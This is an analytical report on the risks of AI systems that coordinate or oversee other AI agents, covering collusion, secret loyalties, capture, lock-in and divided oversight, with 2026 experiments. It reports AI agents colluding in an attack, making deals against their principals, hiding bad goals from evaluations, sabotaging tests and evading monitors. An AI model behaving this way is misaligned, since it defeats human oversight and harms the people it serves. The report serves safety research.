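His reply depends on how independently the AIs fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of turning against people, and people lose control if a majority of the AIs turn. With one AI in charge, the risk is 10%. With nine AIs that fail independently, the chance that at least five turn is about 0.09%. With three copies each of three models, the risk is 2.8% if copies of a model always turn together and the models fail independently. With nine copies of one model that always turn together, the risk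 is 10%, the same as with a single AI.

Members that influence each other are not independent either. The agents at OpenAI may have drawn one another into the attack through their message board, and a Leviathan's members would need a similar channel to agree on whom to stop. Agents can also make agreements at their principals' expense, as some of Anthropic's coding agents did to settle their dispute.

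Screening AI agents before they join a group may not be enough. Hendrycks draws on Christopher Boehm's observation that people with predatory tendencies usually hide them while they expect punishment, so societies have never managed to eliminate such people. AIs might likewise behave well as long as humans could punish them, and current tests might not detect this. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations, which check whether a model has the goals its developers intend, recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to have bad goals.

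They also describe how the problem could grow from one generation to the next. Misaligned agents that do the research can influence the training of their successors and sabotage the tests that might expose them. The successors would then have similar goals and greater ability. A Leviathan that let its AI members design new members would be vulnerable to the same cycle. People still have a chance to interrupt it. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but humans set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions.

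There is also evidence that AIs do not automatically favour one another. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. In some versions, the user claimed to be an AI agent. The models were more likely to refuse these users than humans, especially when the request was to take power from someone else. For those requests, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by other responses) were 2.1 times as high for an AI agent as for a human, compared with 1.4 times for requests that shifted no power.

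These models answered single messages with their reasoning switched off and had nothing of their own to gain, whereas the agents at OpenAI had a shared problem and days to work on it together. Collusion among agents to get around human rules is well documented, but there is no example of AIs working together to take power from people, and the experiments do not show how likely that is.

### The people in charge misuse the system

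A coordinating system could also concentrate power if its AIs obey people perfectly. Davidson and colleagues examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They name three risk factors: leaders may replace their staff with AIs loyal only to those leaders, AIs may have secret loyalties, and a few people may have exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities. All three could arise in an organisation that runs a coordinating system.

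Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders or reveal them to others. Suppose the director of the vegetable market wants to suspend every farm that has criticised her, and needs 20 inspectors to help. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or telling the press, the chance that all 20 comply and keep quiet is about 12%. If she has replaced the inspectors with copies of an AI that always obeys her, nobody inside the organisation will object.

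In some companies, people already see very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them, an estimated 0.0001% of all the activity at most. These reviewers are looking for misbehaving agents, so an improper order from an executive might not be flagged. If a coordinating system handled as much activity, no person would see most of the decisions.

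An AI could also refuse an improper order, but PowerBench results suggest that current models would be an unreliable safeguard. On average, they refused 24% of requests for help taking power from someone else. The figure was 14% when the target was an individual and 41% when it was a whole society. Across all kinds of request in the test, individual models' average refusal rates ranged from 1% to 35%, so a leader who wanted to avoid refusals could choose a compliant model.

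However, Martorell and colleagues' requests didn't name any improper means, and there are fair ways to take power from others, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. The models might refuse more often if someone asked them to rig an election or suspend innocent farms. A safeguard also has to be even-handed, but the models were slightly less willing to help American users take power from people in other countries than to help users in other countries take power from Americans.

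#### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives of AI companies, who could have AI researchers build the loyalty into one generation of models and pass it on to the next. Militaries and governments might then deploy the models without knowing about the loyalty. In a coordinating system, a secretly loyal monitor could overlook one company's breaches, or a judge could decide close cases in that company's favour. Each error would look like the ordinary errors that monitors make.

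Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a classification of these loyalties by when they operate and how much freedom they give the AI. A simple loyalty might make the market's monitor ignore a single named farm. A more flexible one would let the monitor judge case by case what would help the farm's owner.

The evidence for secret loyalties is stronger than for most of the other dangers here. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that people can already train open-weight models to have basic secret loyalties that auditors cannot detect from the models' outputs alone. The paper also reports that a leading model in public use regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model gave that person special weight, but this does not show that anyone intended it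 to.

Kwon and colleagues are fairly optimistic about defences, because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular. An auditor could give the market's monitor the same case under different owners' names and see whether the verdict changes. But the monitor might recognise the test and behave fairly during it. The auditor may also have weaker AI than the company whose models it is examining, which Davidson and colleagues regard as a major obstacle.

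#### Exclusive access and capture

The operator of a coordinating system would know which AIs were strongest, what their weaknesses were and how the system would respond to an attack. If the operator also had the best AI to analyse this information, nobody else could easily check that AI's advice. Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to ask for unrestricted access to the most capable models on grounds of productivity or national security, and employees to find it hard to stop them. Exclusive access would make secret loyalties easier to create and conceal.

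A coordinating system can be captured without a coup. Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, or those who run it, instead of those it should protect. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) gives a fictional example. The US government puts AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would help Apex, the council's economic models predict that blocking it would be disastrous, and the proposal fails. The advisers have been subtly favouring Apex, and no one outside has models good enough to detect it.

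Apex doesn't need a majority on the council because it controls what the other members know. A coordinating system would face the same danger if it bought its monitors from a company it was monitoring. Hadshar adds that experts disagree about whether deliberate power grabs, economic forces or damage to people's understanding of events would matter most. She also sees grounds for hope, because most powerful people would have reason to stop a rival from gaining control at their expense.

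Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI companies themselves are a source of risk and that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He told an interviewer that power had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the people who run a coordinating system may gain power without trying to, so it is not enough to ask whether they want it.

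Governments can misuse AI as well. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The dispute shows that a state may try to remove the limits a developer places on its AI, though it involves no coup. A state could put the same pressure on the operator of a coordinating system.

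No small group has yet used AI to take over a country. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then, and that two also required governments and armies to use AI widely. The individual parts of their argument now have some support, but their account of how the parts would combine into a coup is still a set of scenarios.

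### Does obedient AI make the problem worse?

AI safety researchers often aim for intent alignment, where an AI tries to do what its operators want. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that achieving this would be dangerous if the AI were far more capable than any human, because its operators would gain enormous power and sooner or later some of them would abuse it. Even good operators may change their minds or hand control to worse ones.

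Friederich uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one state to another, and state risks, which last as long as the state does. The danger that the first very advanced AIs have the wrong goals is mostly a transition risk, because it largely goes away once developers learn to set goals reliably. The danger that operators abuse obedient AI is a state risk, because it remains after that. If the first risk is 20% and the second is 1% a year, the cumulative risk of abuse exceeds the first risk after 23 years and reaches 63% in a century. A coordinating system meant to last for generations would therefore need more protection against abuse than the good character of its first directors.

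One response is to let only elected leaders use such AI and set legal limits on what they may do with it. Friederich replies that an obedient AI would not resist a leader who ignored those limits. He compares such an AI to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the constitution. Other people would have to stop the leader, and the AI would help the leader against them.

His alternative is AI that serves society over generations and refuses to become any individual's tool. He compares it to a constitutional court and to universities, whose norms of openness and scepticism help them resist control by powerful people. Such an AI would protect human rights and promote welfare, but it would also have some goals of its own, which humans would satisfy in return for its help. He calls this symbiosis. In the vegetable market, this AI would refuse the director's order to suspend her critics, whoever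 the director was and however she justified it.

Hendrycks requires that a Leviathan not become fully independent of humans. But if it depends on only a few people, they gain its power, and nobody can correct its mistaken judgements if it can refuse all humans. An AI that resists a corrupt director will also resist an honest one who has found a fault in it, unless it can tell the two apart.

Friederich recognises that it may be impossible to predict what goals such AIs would develop, and that some could be disastrous for people. He also says the right strategy depends on whether misaligned AI or misuse of aligned AI is the greater danger, because trying to build symbiotic AI before undemocratic rivals do could leave too little time to make it safe. He later came to think that a good outcome may require developers to slow down radically. His argument is a strong reason not to treat obedience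 as a complete solution, but no one has shown how to build the alternative.

### The system works, but nobody can change it

A coordinating system might keep the peace, resist corruption and still do lasting harm by enforcing bad rules. This could happen under a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

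A singleton can exist without a dictator, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code that enforces itself. The code might tell agents to favour others that follow it. Once enough agents do so, the rest have a reason to join, and eventually everyone follows it. A successful AI Leviathan could work like this, and so could an AI immune system whose standards emerge from interaction among AIs. There might then be no single person or AI that could repeal a bad rule.

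A singleton's great advantage is that it can solve problems that independent powers cannot, such as arms races, and its great disadvantage is that there is no alternative if it goes wrong. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. None of these corrections would work under a bad singleton. Bostrom notes that a good singleton could preserve some of them by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within it.

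AI could make such an order last much longer. Human regimes often weaken when a leader dies or officials lose faith in the cause, but an AI can keep exact copies of its goals and need not grow old. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI cut that chance to 0.02%, the figure would be about 3,500 years.

Davidson and colleagues draw on *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), who argue that AIs able to do any human task would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. A regime that controlled the whole world could lock in its rule this way, but outsiders could still intervene against a regime that controlled only one country, unless they had signed treaties promising not to.

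Rules can also become permanent because some members benefit from them. Suppose the Leviathan's charter can change only if members with two-thirds of the total power agree. In the earlier example with n equal to 1, the strongest AI has 34% of the power, so it could veto every amendment even though it could not defeat the other nine. Lowering the threshold would make bad rules easier to remove, but it would also make it easier for a temporary majority to repeal protections the others rely on.

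#### Can enforcement be narrow?

A possible safeguard is to strictly limit what the system enforces. It might only stop AIs from attacking other members or seizing control of weapons, and leave everything else to ordinary politics. A mistaken rule against attacking other members would also do less harm than a mistaken rule about how the whole economy should run. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that works so discreetly that people barely notice it. He warns against assuming that it would micromanage and expand its powers as large human bureaucracies do.

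But the system may have to watch almost everything to enforce even a narrow rule. An AI preparing to seize power might begin by renting computers, recruiting agents and raising money, all of which honest AIs do too. The system would need access to the records of both to tell them apart, and its operators could use those records for other purposes. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attack. The operator of the vegetable market could keep a rule against "threats to the market" unchanged for decades while applying it to more and more of her critics.

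Powers are most likely to expand during emergencies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that states have often used crises to bypass democratic checks. Its remedies include clauses that automatically end emergency AI systems, independent boards that can revoke the systems' authority, and public reports on what the systems do. For instance, the market operator might be allowed to suspend sellers without a hearing during a food shortage, but lose that power after 30 days unless an outside board renewed it.

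Such a clause works only if somebody can enforce it against the operator. The board cannot rely on an expiry date to stop a system that controls its own computers and can block the board's access. The limits on a coordinating system therefore have to be physical as well as legal. For example, people it cannot overrule could keep control of its electricity or its data centres.

The concern about locked-in rules rests almost entirely on argument. No singleton has existed, and no one has tested whether an AI can preserve an institution's goals for even a decade. The arguments are still worth acting on early, because if bad rules were locked in, people could not correct them after seeing their effects.

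### Would it be safer to have no coordinating system?

Without a coordinating system, one company, country or AI might gain a decisive technological advantage and form a singleton. Bostrom argues that if people created a singleton first, it could share the benefits more equally. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. If so, refusing to build a coordinating system might only let whoever gained that advantage choose the rules.

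This reply has limits. Even if a singleton eventually forms, it need not form soon, and people may learn how to design a better one if they wait. Bostrom also warns that trying to create one by force while rivals still have significant power could be damaging and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too. Treaties and ordinary law can solve some coordination problems without a single authority.

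Whether the system reduces the overall danger depends on how much it lowers the chance that a single winner takes over, and on how likely it is to fall into the wrong hands. Nobody can yet estimate either well. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 30% without the system and 10% with it. If the system also has an independent 15% chance of falling into the wrong hands, the combined risk is 23.5%, which is lower than the risk without it. If that chance is 25%, the combined risk rises to 32.5%, and the world would be safer without the system. The break-even point is about 22%.

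Davidson and colleagues advise governments against a related step, merging their country's leading AI projects into one, unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They say any such project needs protection against coups from the start. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections. But one person alone cannot remove others, such as terms of service built into the technology, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never try.

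## Would dividing the power among several overseers help?

Under polycentric oversight, several independent bodies with overlapping responsibilities watch the same agents, and none is in charge of the others. In the vegetable market, the operator, the city's competition office and a consumers' association might each run their own monitors, and suspending a grower might require two of them to agree. The market's director could then no longer get rid of her critics alone. Dividing oversight helps most against misuse and capture. It does little about an AI that becomes stronger than everyone else, because splitting an overseer into three does not make it stronger.

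How much division helps depends on how many overseers have to agree. Suppose each of three overseers has a 15% chance of falling into the wrong hands and a 10% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, all independently:

| Who can suspend an agent | Chance that the wrong people control suspensions | Chance that a dangerous agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 15% | 10% |
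| Any one of three | 39% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 6% | 3% |
| Only all three together | 0.3% | 27% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single overseer on both measures. But if whatever corrupts or disables one overseer does the same to the others, every rule gives 15% and 10%, and the extra overseers only add expense.

A designer can also divide power by function. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, has three branches. Agents write the contracts that set budgets and deadlines, software carries out the contracts, and people judge disputes. The agents decide what work gets done, but only people can change the rules for evaluating them.

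### What makes overseers independent?

*High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that AIs could criticise, supervise and even rewrite one another, and that the right arrangement might be safe even if no single AI was. For that to work, the overseers have to differ in whatever could make them fail together:

| What should differ | What could happen in the market if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Models | One weakness defeats every monitor |
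| Developers | A company builds the same secret loyalty into every overseer's AI |
| Data | All three rely on the operator's logs, which are false |
| Incentives | All three live on fees from one large grower, so none will suspend it |
| Operators | One official can order all three to look away |

Buying AI from different developers is the easiest of these steps, but AI monitors from different developers still share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, so using several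 developers helps somewhat.

An overseer could instead choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts to estimate how differently the models produce text. Pairs that differed more on this measure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten other sets of tests. Once the researchers accounted for this measure, differences in what the answers meant were not linked to fewer shared errors. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors with the existing judge. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one helped more.

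The organisations need to be independent too. Idowu and colleagues would separate the people who build agents from those who monitor them, have outside reviewers examine training updates, and regularly change the AI models that do the overseeing. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens don't have to rely on the companies' AI.

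### Can rivalry keep AIs from colluding?

The researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can get trustworthy answers from very capable AIs without trusting any of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing a large task among many systems. If a city wanted a new plan for rationing food, rival AIs would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would then choose a plan, advised by competing AIs. Specialised agents would carry it out in small steps while other AIs monitored the work and reported to people.

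The obvious danger is that all these AIs collude. Drexler lists six conditions that make this easier, six opposite conditions that make it harder, and ordinary design choices that produce the second kind:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | How to arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs have to take part | Many have to take part | Have several systems propose answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
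| The AIs have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Give proposers and critics opposing tasks |
| Any AI can talk to any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Connect only the systems that need to communicate |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision is separate and hard to observe | Use fixed models that do not remember earlier problems |
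| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Train each system only on what its task requires |

The second condition has an especially large effect. If each critic has a 20% chance of exposing a dangerous flaw in a plan, the flaw gets past a single critic 80% of the time. Ten independent critics would reduce that to about 11%, but ten copies that always behave alike would leave it at 80%.

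The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under nearly all the conditions in the first column. There were hundreds of them, but most were copies of one model, they shared a message board for days, and the attack could go ahead without those that refused. The incident therefore shows how far ordinary practice can be from Drexler's design, but it does not refute him. His conditions are also easier to meet for AIs that answer separate questions than for agents that trade every day, which need memory and can see one another's prices; Anthropic's simulated sellers kept prices high without exchanging messages.

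#### Yudkowsky's objection

When Drexler posted a version of this argument online in 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the standard objection. Yudkowsky thinks it is arrogant to expect that people can make twenty much smarter AIs betray each other when all twenty would do better by cooperating. The AIs may find a strategy that the people who set them up never considered. For example, each AI might predict what the others will do and cooperate if they seem likely enough to cooperate too. People could not join such a pact, because they cannot predict the AIs well enough.

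Much therefore depends on how well the AIs can predict each other. Suppose ten critics notice a flaw. Each gains G if all ten stay silent, while a critic that reports the flaw earns a reward R. If a critic is 90% sure that each of the other nine will stay silent, the chance that all nine do is only 39%, so it does better to report unless G is more than about 2.6 times R. If it is 99% sure of each, the chance is 91%, and it does better to stay silent once G exceeds R by about a tenth. Designers can raise the reward, but the reward needed grows as the critics get better at predicting each other.

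Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem", not just general claims about smart entities. He claimed only that people can create conditions in which collusion fails, not that it would fail in every group of AIs. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and he accepted that people might be able to keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating. But he asked how anybody could use those AIs to protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so people could use them to build strong defences first.

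Other critics pointed out that copies of one model may collude and that language models share much of their knowledge because they learn from the same text. Drexler agrees that a designer must sometimes count copies as a single source of information. He adds that some limits work even on copies. An auditor can restart a copy from a saved state and test it under many conditions, which makes deception riskier.

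Drexler is right that nobody has proved collusion is inevitable. But a city that relied on preventing collusion for its safety would need positive evidence that the design works, and nobody can yet test the design on AIs much smarter than their designers.

AIs that restrain each other may still not protect people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to a Foresight Institute book that expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. The post warns that AIs could cooperate voluntarily with each other and still act towards humans like an unchecked government.

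### Would many AIs merge into one?

Several AIs cannot check each other if they become a single agent. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each knowing things the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but find it harder to make everyone inside serve the company's goals. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because they could create a third AI to act for both.

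In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai describes such a merger as combining utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number that shows how much an agent wants it. Suppose two overseers' AIs rate three policies, the first at 10, 7 and 0, and the second at 0, 7 and 10. A merged AI that maximised the average would choose the middle policy, which both rate at 7. If they had tossed a coin between their favourites, each would have expected only 5. Both AIs gain from the merger, but the public loses a check because the two overseers now share a single AI.

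Dai also notes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that does not. If merging is a great advantage, the safer AI may struggle to compete.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* gives two reasons to doubt that merging would be so easy. Future AIs may not have explicit utility functions, in which case they would be no better able to combine their goals than people are. They might also be unable to confirm each other's goals by reading code, which the post compares to people studying each other's brain scans. Current research supports the second reason. Mohsin and Rahman's first probe could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused, even with full access to the model's activations.

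The researcher Matthew Barnett expects AIs to gradually become better than people at coordinating. If so, people should notice power becoming concentrated before the harm is extreme, and could stop the process if its drawbacks became too great. He thinks people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, so humans will not face a perfectly united group of AIs while still in charge. He also expects law, trade and compromise to survive, because even powerful agents usually lose less by using them than by going to war.

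His argument about law is plausible, but even if it is right, the weaker side may get bad terms. Suppose a group of AIs and a group of people dispute property worth 100. If the AIs have a 70% chance of winning a fight that costs each side 20, they expect to get 50 by fighting and the people expect 10. Both sides should prefer any settlement that gives the AIs between 50 and 90. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95% and the cost falls to 5, they will accept nothing below 90, so the people keep at most a tenth of the property even though the law still holds.

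Gradual change also helps only if people notice it while they can still reverse it. The message board at OpenAI grew for days, but the company connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had shut them out. And if AIs keep getting better at coordinating, even a gradual process could end with a single agent.

### Isolated AIs that judge each other

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, would prevent AIs from colluding by cutting off almost all contact. The protocol is for superintelligences, meaning AIs that surpass every human in all intellectual abilities. Each one runs in its own "box" and cannot communicate with people or directly with the other AIs. All it can do is use a shared record, where it may submit:

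- a proof that it is aligned, to which outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software;
- a request to modify itself;
- a report that another AI has hidden a message in a submission.

The other AIs judge each submission without seeing one another's verdicts. An AI gains reputation for correct verdicts and loses it for wrong ones. An AI may leave its box once it has a high reputation and several other AIs with high reputations have accepted its proof. After the first release, an AI that is already free must also review each case. If the others find that an AI has hidden a message, the system terminates that AI.

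The protocol identifies correct verdicts without a human judge by looking for the largest group of AIs whose verdicts usually agree and treating that group's majority verdict as correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree, while liars who did not prepare an answer probably won't.

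The mathematical argument uses the same idea. Suppose each honest AI makes mistakes 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two honest AIs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees at random, half the time. With ten AIs and a rule that every pair in the group must agree at least 66% of the time, about 200 submissions are enough to identify exactly the honest AIs with 99% probability.

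The protocol depends heavily on its assumption about dishonest AIs. AIs trained on similar text may share a bias and agree without any contact, just as two lying students may both blame the front right tyre because it comes to mind first. Suppose six of the ten AIs approve every proof because each has the goal of freeing AIs. They always agree, so they form the largest group. The protocol would then treat the four honest AIs as mistaken, lower their reputations and release AIs with faulty proofs.

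Negozio assumes that someone can make the AIs different enough to prevent this, but does not explain how. The protocol also lets the AIs decide what "aligned" means, on the conjecture that highly intelligent minds converge on the truth. And it assumes that if no AI reports a hidden message, none has received one, although an AI that received one might keep quiet.

People could not correct a mistaken majority, because the protocol excludes them from every judgement. Negozio also acknowledges that more boxes mean more chances of escape. If each box had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one escape from ten boxes would be about 18%. The protocol is still only theoretical. Its useful lesson for nearer-term overseers is that each should reach its verdict before seeing the others', which at least stops them from copying each other.

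### When AI agents govern AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 gave some current AI agents authority over others. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) asked whether agents would form several competing centres of authority by themselves. An agent could stay independent or join a group under another agent, called its centre. Each group had a fixed loss of 1 per round, which its members shared equally. Members also lost 0.6 per round by giving up control, and the centre could take 0.4 per round from any of them.

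With these numbers, a well-behaved group has both a minimum and a maximum size. An independent agent's cost is 1. In a group of two, each member's total cost is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so joining is not worthwhile, but in a group of three it falls to about 0.93.

The maximum group size is seven because the threat of one member leaving does not restrain the centre of a larger group. A centre that takes from one member gains about 1.96 in the five rounds before that member can leave. If the member never returns and nobody replaces it, the centre must cover a larger share of the cost from then on. The centre loses about 2.26 this way in a group of seven, which is more than it gained, but only 1.70 in a group of eight. With at most seven members per group, 30 agents would need at least five centres.

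Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna and 20 periods of five rounds. At least two groups of three to seven agents existed in 117 of the 200 periods, with some of these periods in every simulation. But the groups did not last. They grew, sometimes to 14 agents, until their centres took from members. Members then left, and new groups formed.

Having several centres did little to protect members. In the five simulations that began with no centre, centres took from members 42% of the time after the first period and kept 92% of what the agents saved by sharing costs. In the five that began with one centre over everybody, centres did so 53% of the time and kept 104% of the savings, leaving members worse off overall than if they had stayed independent.

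The threat of leaving was weak because centres could find replacements. The researchers also gave the larger GPT-6 Sol nearly 2,000 of the situations Luna centres had faced. Sol chose to take from additional members in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. When only Sol did so, it usually explained that new or returning members would make up for any losses, while Luna's explanations focused on the higher costs that would follow.

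The experiment was simplified. Members always found out when a centre took from them, and the rules then forced them to leave. Each simulation used copies of one model, and Sol never ran a society of its own. The centres competed for members but could not investigate or restrain each other. The results are therefore a reason for caution about letting agents choose among rival overseers, but weaker evidence about having several overseers watch the same agents.

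#### Does openness keep overseers honest?

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied leaders that other agents could bribe for lenient treatment. They ran 4,320 games in which five agents received points each round and could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. One agent led the group for all 15 rounds and could fine the others. In some games, members could also offer the leader points. Every agent in a game ran on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, apart from a scripted free rider in some games.

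Luna leaders fined members less if they offered payment. Leaders told only to maximise their own points fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 if they offered one. For leaders told to put the group's earnings first, the fines were 2.3 and 0.7 points. Allowing payments lowered the Luna groups' total earnings by 5% to 8%. Haiku agents rarely offered payments, but their leaders often fined members so heavily that the fines used up much of what the group gained by cooperating.

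Making such favouritism visible to everyone did not reliably raise earnings. In other games, all members saw past contributions, offers to the leader and fines. When members chose freely whether to pay, this disclosure lowered earnings by 7% in Luna groups with self-interested leaders, raised them by 9% in Haiku groups with leaders that put the group first, and otherwise made no clear difference. When the group included the scripted free rider, which always offered the leader one point, disclosure lowered earnings by 4% to 15% in five of the six combinations of model and leader's instructions.

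A likely reason is that members saw free riding go unpunished and copied it, but could not replace the leader. Baltaji and Varshney disclosed everything at once, so they can't say whether the members' behaviour or the leader's caused the harm. They also cite a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which open channels helped cheating spread among research agents but let honest agents detect and organise against it.

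#### Can agents vote out a bad overseer?

Elections give members the power that Baltaji and Varshney's agents lacked. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim, the simulation in which agents share a limited resource such as a lake. In each cycle, candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the other agents voted. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare scores by 55% and more than doubled how long they survived. Voters most often chose candidates who cared about the group. However, the researchers had written these personalities into the candidates' instructions, so voters saw clear differences between them.

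Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* that elections rarely replaced the agent in charge. Five agents played a similar game with a common fund, and every five rounds they elected a manager who could punish and reward the others. Groups built from a single model never replaced their first manager in 27 elections. Groups of different models did so in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Grok and Claude.

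The managers usually kept their positions because the agents who voted against them split their votes among several rivals. If a manager gets two of the five votes and three rivals get one each, the manager wins even though most agents voted for somebody else. A second round between the top two candidates might change that, but the experiment did not include one.

Paying the manager a salary also led more models to offer private deals for votes. Only Claude and Qwen did this without a salary, compared with five of the six models (all but GPT-4o) when the manager was paid. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end, the agents honored only 18%.

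Openness had a better effect here than in Baltaji and Varshney's games. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke their promises about contributions. When punishment was anonymous, they broke them in 2% to 4% of cases. These differences are small, and Seyedin and colleagues ran each version of the game only five times, with models that are now old. Still, people designing a market where agents elect an overseer should not assume that the agents will remove a bad one. They could set a fixed term, which would end the overseer's power however the agents voted.

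### What division costs

Overseers with separate territories can leave gaps. Suppose three markets each limit a buyer to one week's stock. The hotel chain's agent could buy a week's stock in all three, and each overseer would see only a permitted order. Overlapping territories close this gap but duplicate the work. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model, the total cost per round is 1 for one group of 30 agents and 5 for five groups of six. If any overseer can block an order, overlap also causes more false alarms. Three monitors that each independently flag 1% of honest orders would together block about 3%.

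Voting takes time, so a committee could easily act as late as the circuit breaker that received delayed information in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulated buying rush. AgentCity handles this by automatically freezing suspect work if the human judges do not respond. The vegetable market could let any one overseer pause an agent for an hour but require two of the three to suspend it for longer. It would also need to limit how often each overseer could order a pause. Otherwise, a captured overseer could keep an honest grower out by pausing it every hour.

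If growers can choose who oversees them, and overseers depend on growers' fees, overseers may also compete for growers by being lenient. The city can avoid this by assigning overseers to growers or by paying overseers from a common fund, though whoever controls the fund then has some power over all the overseers.

Finally, overseers can give conflicting orders. The competition office might tell growers to publish their prices so that buyers can compare them, while the operator tells growers to hide their prices so that they cannot match each other's. Someone has to settle such disputes, and if they also ran the monitors and imposed the penalties, the market would again have a single overseer. A court that only decided which order applied would have much less power, but the overseers would still need a reason to obey it.

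## Who should oversee the coordinating system?

A court can settle disputes between overseers, but somebody must also appoint the people who run a coordinating system, investigate complaints about them and dismiss them if necessary. The body that does this needs access to the system's records and computers, and it must be competent enough to understand them and quick enough to act before harm spreads. It should also be independent, so that it loses nothing by reporting a problem, and replaceable if it goes wrong.

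Removability is easy to undervalue. Suppose a good overseer has a chance a of going bad in any year, for instance through capture, and others have a chance r of replacing a bad one with a good one. In the long run, the overseer is bad for this share of the time:

a / (a + r).

If a is 5% and r is 10%, the overseer is bad a third of the time. Halving a through more careful appointments would reduce this to a fifth. Leaving a at 5% but raising r to 50% would reduce it to an eleventh.

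### How six candidates compare

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Speed | Independence | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Complete for their own models, none for rivals' | High | Fast | Low | Low for outsiders |
| Marketplace and platform operators | All activity on the platform, but not the models | Mixed | Fast | Low if they also trade there | Members can leave if they have an alternative |
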